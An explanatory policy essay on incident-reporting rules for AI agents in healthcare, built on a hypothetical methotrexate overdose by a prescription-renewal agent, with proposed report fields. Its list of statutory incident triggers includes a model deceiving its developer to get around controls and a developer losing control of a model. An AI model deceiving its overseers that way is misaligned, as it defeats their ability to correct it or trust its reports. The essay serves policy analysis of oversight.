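American state laws on advanced models concentrate on catastrophes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the term covers four events:

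- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

An agent that leaves a field at its default has made an ordinary mistake and would hardly count as out of control. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

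American rules on medical devices (21 CFR Part 803) suit the overdose better. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury to the FDA. A hospital has 10 working days to report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or a death to both the manufacturer and the FDA. Doctors' offices are exempt. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury.

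All of this depends on whether the agent is legally a device. US law exempts much record and decision-support software, and the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's renewal pilot. A company might therefore assume its own renewal agent is exempt.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Overdose | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Applies, but the high-risk rules have not started | No | No |
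| EU device rules | In force | If the agent is a device | If the agent is a device |
| EU rule for general-purpose models | In force | Perhaps | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | No | No |
| US device rules | In force | If the agent is a device | If the agent is a device (manufacturer only) |

If the agent is not a device, no rule in the table covers the near miss, and in the United States none covers the overdose either. The clinic could still use the hospital's own system for reporting medication errors. If it had done so after the near miss, someone might have changed the default before the second patient was harmed.

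Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely track near misses, but that no widely used system does so for AI. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The developer of an agent therefore can't rely on automated alerts to find every failure.

Public databases fill some of the gap. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and includes near misses. The OECD's monitor collects incidents from the news, where one clinic's overdose is unlikely to appear. These databases can show that a failure has happened before, as ISMP Canada's search for earlier fluorouracil deaths did. They are much less useful for finding causes because, as Ezell and colleagues point out, voluntary reports usually leave out sensitive evidence such as the agent's reasoning trace.

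### Who gets to call it user error

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) applies a but-for test to decide whether an AI system caused the harm, and an indirect link is enough. In one of its examples, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to spot. A doctor's involvement therefore doesn't relieve the provider of its duty to report.

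But the draft also excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". The provider is the first to judge whether an error was unexpected, and it can avoid filing a report by saying that it was. That would be hard to justify in the methotrexate case, because experiments have repeatedly shown that people miss errors in software's suggestions.

The device rules handle this better. US regulations list user error among the ways a device can contribute to an injury, so a manufacturer can't escape reporting by blaming the user. The EU's device rules count use errors caused by a product's ergonomic design as incidents. The AI Act guidance would be safer with a similar provision.

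Under the draft, a hospital that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the hospital takes on the provider's duties. The hospital should keep its own written account of the facts either way, because the regulator may receive only the provider's version.

Article 73 also requires the provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. The Commission's draft lists software updates, configuration changes and modified log files among the changes to consider. The engineer at Bridgend who moved rejected glucose readings back into the main database made this kind of change. A hospital can put the same rule into its vendor contract without waiting for 2028.

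### When to ask about cause

The EU and the OECD ask about causes at different stages. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's initial report has two open questions, "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?" In the Commission's *Reporting Template* (2025), a draft form for high-risk systems, the provider gives its evaluation of root causes only in the final report.

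The OECD's framework collects more information at the start. The person reporting states whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can choose categories such as human error, overreliance and intentional misuse. They can also describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, has proposed a similarly detailed form.

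When incidents are categorized early, a regulator can count them and may notice a cluster within weeks. Open questions often get answers with too little detail to analyze, as happened with many staff reports of ordering errors.

The category first assigned to an incident often changes after an investigation, as the Swedish reports of software problems showed. "Overreliance" is particularly hard to judge on the first day because it depends on what the doctor could see, how much time there was and how often the agent had been right before, and nobody will have checked these yet.

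It makes more sense to immediately record facts that could soon be lost, such as the software version, what the doctor's screen showed and the length of the queue, in fixed fields and leave the causes for later. If a regulator wants early categories of cause to spot clusters of incidents, it can mark them as provisional and require an update.

Sidhu and colleagues propose a form that partly does this. The person reporting first describes what the system did, without explaining why, then ticks as many suspected factors as apply, including "unknown". They can mark dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown, but the form has no such marking for causes, which are usually the least certain part. Sidhu and colleagues also describe an older classification that labels each cause of an AI failure "known" or "potential", and the new form could easily do the same.

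### Fields to add

The fields below would make a report on an agent's dosing error more useful. Each addresses a problem that investigators of medication errors have encountered.

| Field | Finding that supports it |
|---|---|
| Versions and settings of the model, scaffolding and tools | At UCSF, a default unit turned an order for one tablet into 38½ |
| What the agent had permission to do | Vanderbilt's drug cabinet allowed nurses to override the lock on a paralytic |
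| What the human reviewer saw, and for how long | In the potassium case, a doctor took an old blood result for a current one |
| What checks existed, and what information each used | Both nurses in the fluorouracil case had the same misleading label |
| Rerun results, with the number of runs | One of five nurses repeated the fatal fluorouracil rate, so a single rerun would probably have missed the problem |
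| Causes, as many as apply | Researchers needed 47 codes to describe 24 Swedish prescribing incidents |
| Confidence in each cause | Almost half of the incidents in the other Swedish study changed category |
| Who identified the causes, and what interest they have | IT experts and clinicians explained the same 12 errors differently |
| Missing evidence | At Bridgend, nobody could tell whether missing readings had ever existed |

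The form deliberately has no field for culpability, which is a separate question from cause. Managers who think someone's conduct needs review should open a separate file. Staff will be less open about what they saw and did if the same form is used to decide whether they keep their jobs.

When one fault affects several patients, each patient should have a separate report, and the reports should share a reference number. According to Sidhu and colleagues, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many is an open problem. This system lets a regulator count it either way.

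### The methotrexate overdose, reported twice

Suppose the agent's vendor fills in the form the day after the hospital calls. Three weeks later, a hospital pharmacist and one of the vendor's engineers fill it in again together.

| Field | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Doctor approved an incorrect frequency | Agent entered 15 mg and left the frequency at "daily"; doctor approved; pharmacy dispensed; patient took 90 mg in six days |
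| Versions and settings | "AI renewal assistant" | Exact versions of the model, scaffolding and ordering tool; default frequency "daily" |
| Permissions | Blank | Could draft renewals but not send them without a doctor's approval |
| What the doctor saw | "Full order available for review" | Drug and dose on a summary line; frequency visible only after a click; 64 renewals in 32 minutes |
| Checks | "Physician review" | Doctor and pharmacist; no block on daily methotrexate |
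| Reruns | "Could not reproduce" | "Daily" left in place in 11 of 50 runs; in 0 of 50 when the field started blank |
| Causes and confidence | "User error" | Default frequency (high); agent did not check it (high); no block on daily orders (high); frequency hidden from doctor (moderate); time pressure (low) |
| Who identified the causes | Blank | Hospital pharmacist and vendor's engineer; the hospital chose the default, and the vendor designed the summary line |
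| Missing evidence | Blank | Pharmacist who dispensed the drug not yet interviewed |
| Action | Doctor reminded to check orders | Blank frequency field; block on daily orders; frequency on summary line; earlier near miss linked |

The facts in the first report are correct, but "user error" is not a full explanation. The doctor approved the order and could have seen all of it with one click. The vendor reran the agent once and got a correct prescription, which would happen 78% of the time at the error rate found later. But the only action taken was a reminder to one doctor, so the agent would keep making the mistake.

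With 50 runs of each setup, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 13% to 35% with the "daily" default and 0% to 7% with a blank field. This is strong evidence that the default raised the failure rate, at least for this patient's record.

The second report is also unfinished. Confidence that the hidden frequency contributed to the error is only moderate because nobody has tested the screen. The hospital could show the same queue to doctors from another clinic, with the frequency visible to half of them, and count how many in each group notice the error. Time pressure is also a plausible cause because renewals took an average of 30 seconds, but the average doesn't show how long the doctor spent on this order.

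The second report does not establish whether the doctor was at fault. But if managers later ask whether colleagues would have approved the same order, they can use the report to check what those colleagues would have seen.

### Burden, privacy and trade secrets

The longer form takes more work because people have to do the interviews and plan the reruns, though software can fill in versions, permissions and times from the logs. Staff already report only a fraction of errors, and a long form could discourage them further. A hospital could keep the full form for serious harm and for near misses that could have caused it, and ask for only the first few facts in other cases. At ten minutes each, short reports on 20 minor near misses a month would take a clinic less than three and a half hours.

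Regulators would also have more reports to read. Article 73 requires national authorities to take appropriate measures within seven days of a notification, which would be impractical for thousands of harmless errors. It would be better to send most near misses to an organization that analyzes them in bulk and alerts the regulator to patterns.

Privacy is harder to protect, because an agent's log may contain the patient's whole medical history. Removing the patient's name may not be enough. Anyone who knew about Pablo Garcia's rare disease could have recognized an anonymous report of a teenager given 38½ antibiotic tablets. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. The report should include only the part of the log relevant to the error, and the hospital should keep the full log under restricted access. The hospital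 will eventually have to delete the log, but it should wait long enough to catch errors that take months to surface.

A vendor may have good reason to keep its system prompt and scaffolding code from competitors, and it can disclose those only to investigators, as Ezell and colleagues suggest. But version numbers and rerun counts reveal little about how a product works, and every customer can already see the approval screen. A vendor that calls these trade secrets is more likely to be protecting itself from blame.

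### Reports that can end up in court

Legal exposure is the most serious objection. The second methotrexate report would be very useful to the patient's lawyer, so the hospital's and vendor's lawyers might prefer the first. Staff also have reason to be careful, since RaDonda Vaught's own statements helped convict her.

Disclaimers help only a little, because a lawyer may still be able to use the facts in the report. The Commission's template includes a statement that submitting the form does not represent a conclusion that its contents are complete or accurate. Under American device regulations, a report is similarly not necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm.

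Protected reporting limits how courts or employers can use a report. American pilots can describe their own mistakes to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which removes identifying details. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but crimes and accidents do not qualify.

In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 allows hospitals to send their incident analyses to federally listed patient safety organizations. With some exceptions, the law keeps these analyses out of lawsuits and disciplinary proceedings, but the patient's original medical record remains available. A software vendor is generally not a health care provider under the act, so its own analysis may lack protection unless the vendor works through a hospital or one of these organizations.

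Too much protection would let companies hide known dangers. Vanderbilt's failure to report Charlene Murphey's death and the gag clauses in vendors' contracts are good reasons to worry about this. A reasonable compromise would protect the analysis and the names of staff who report, but leave the logs, screens and software versions available to the patient. It should also require a vendor that discovers a dangerous default to warn every customer using it, even if it hasn't harmed anyone yet.
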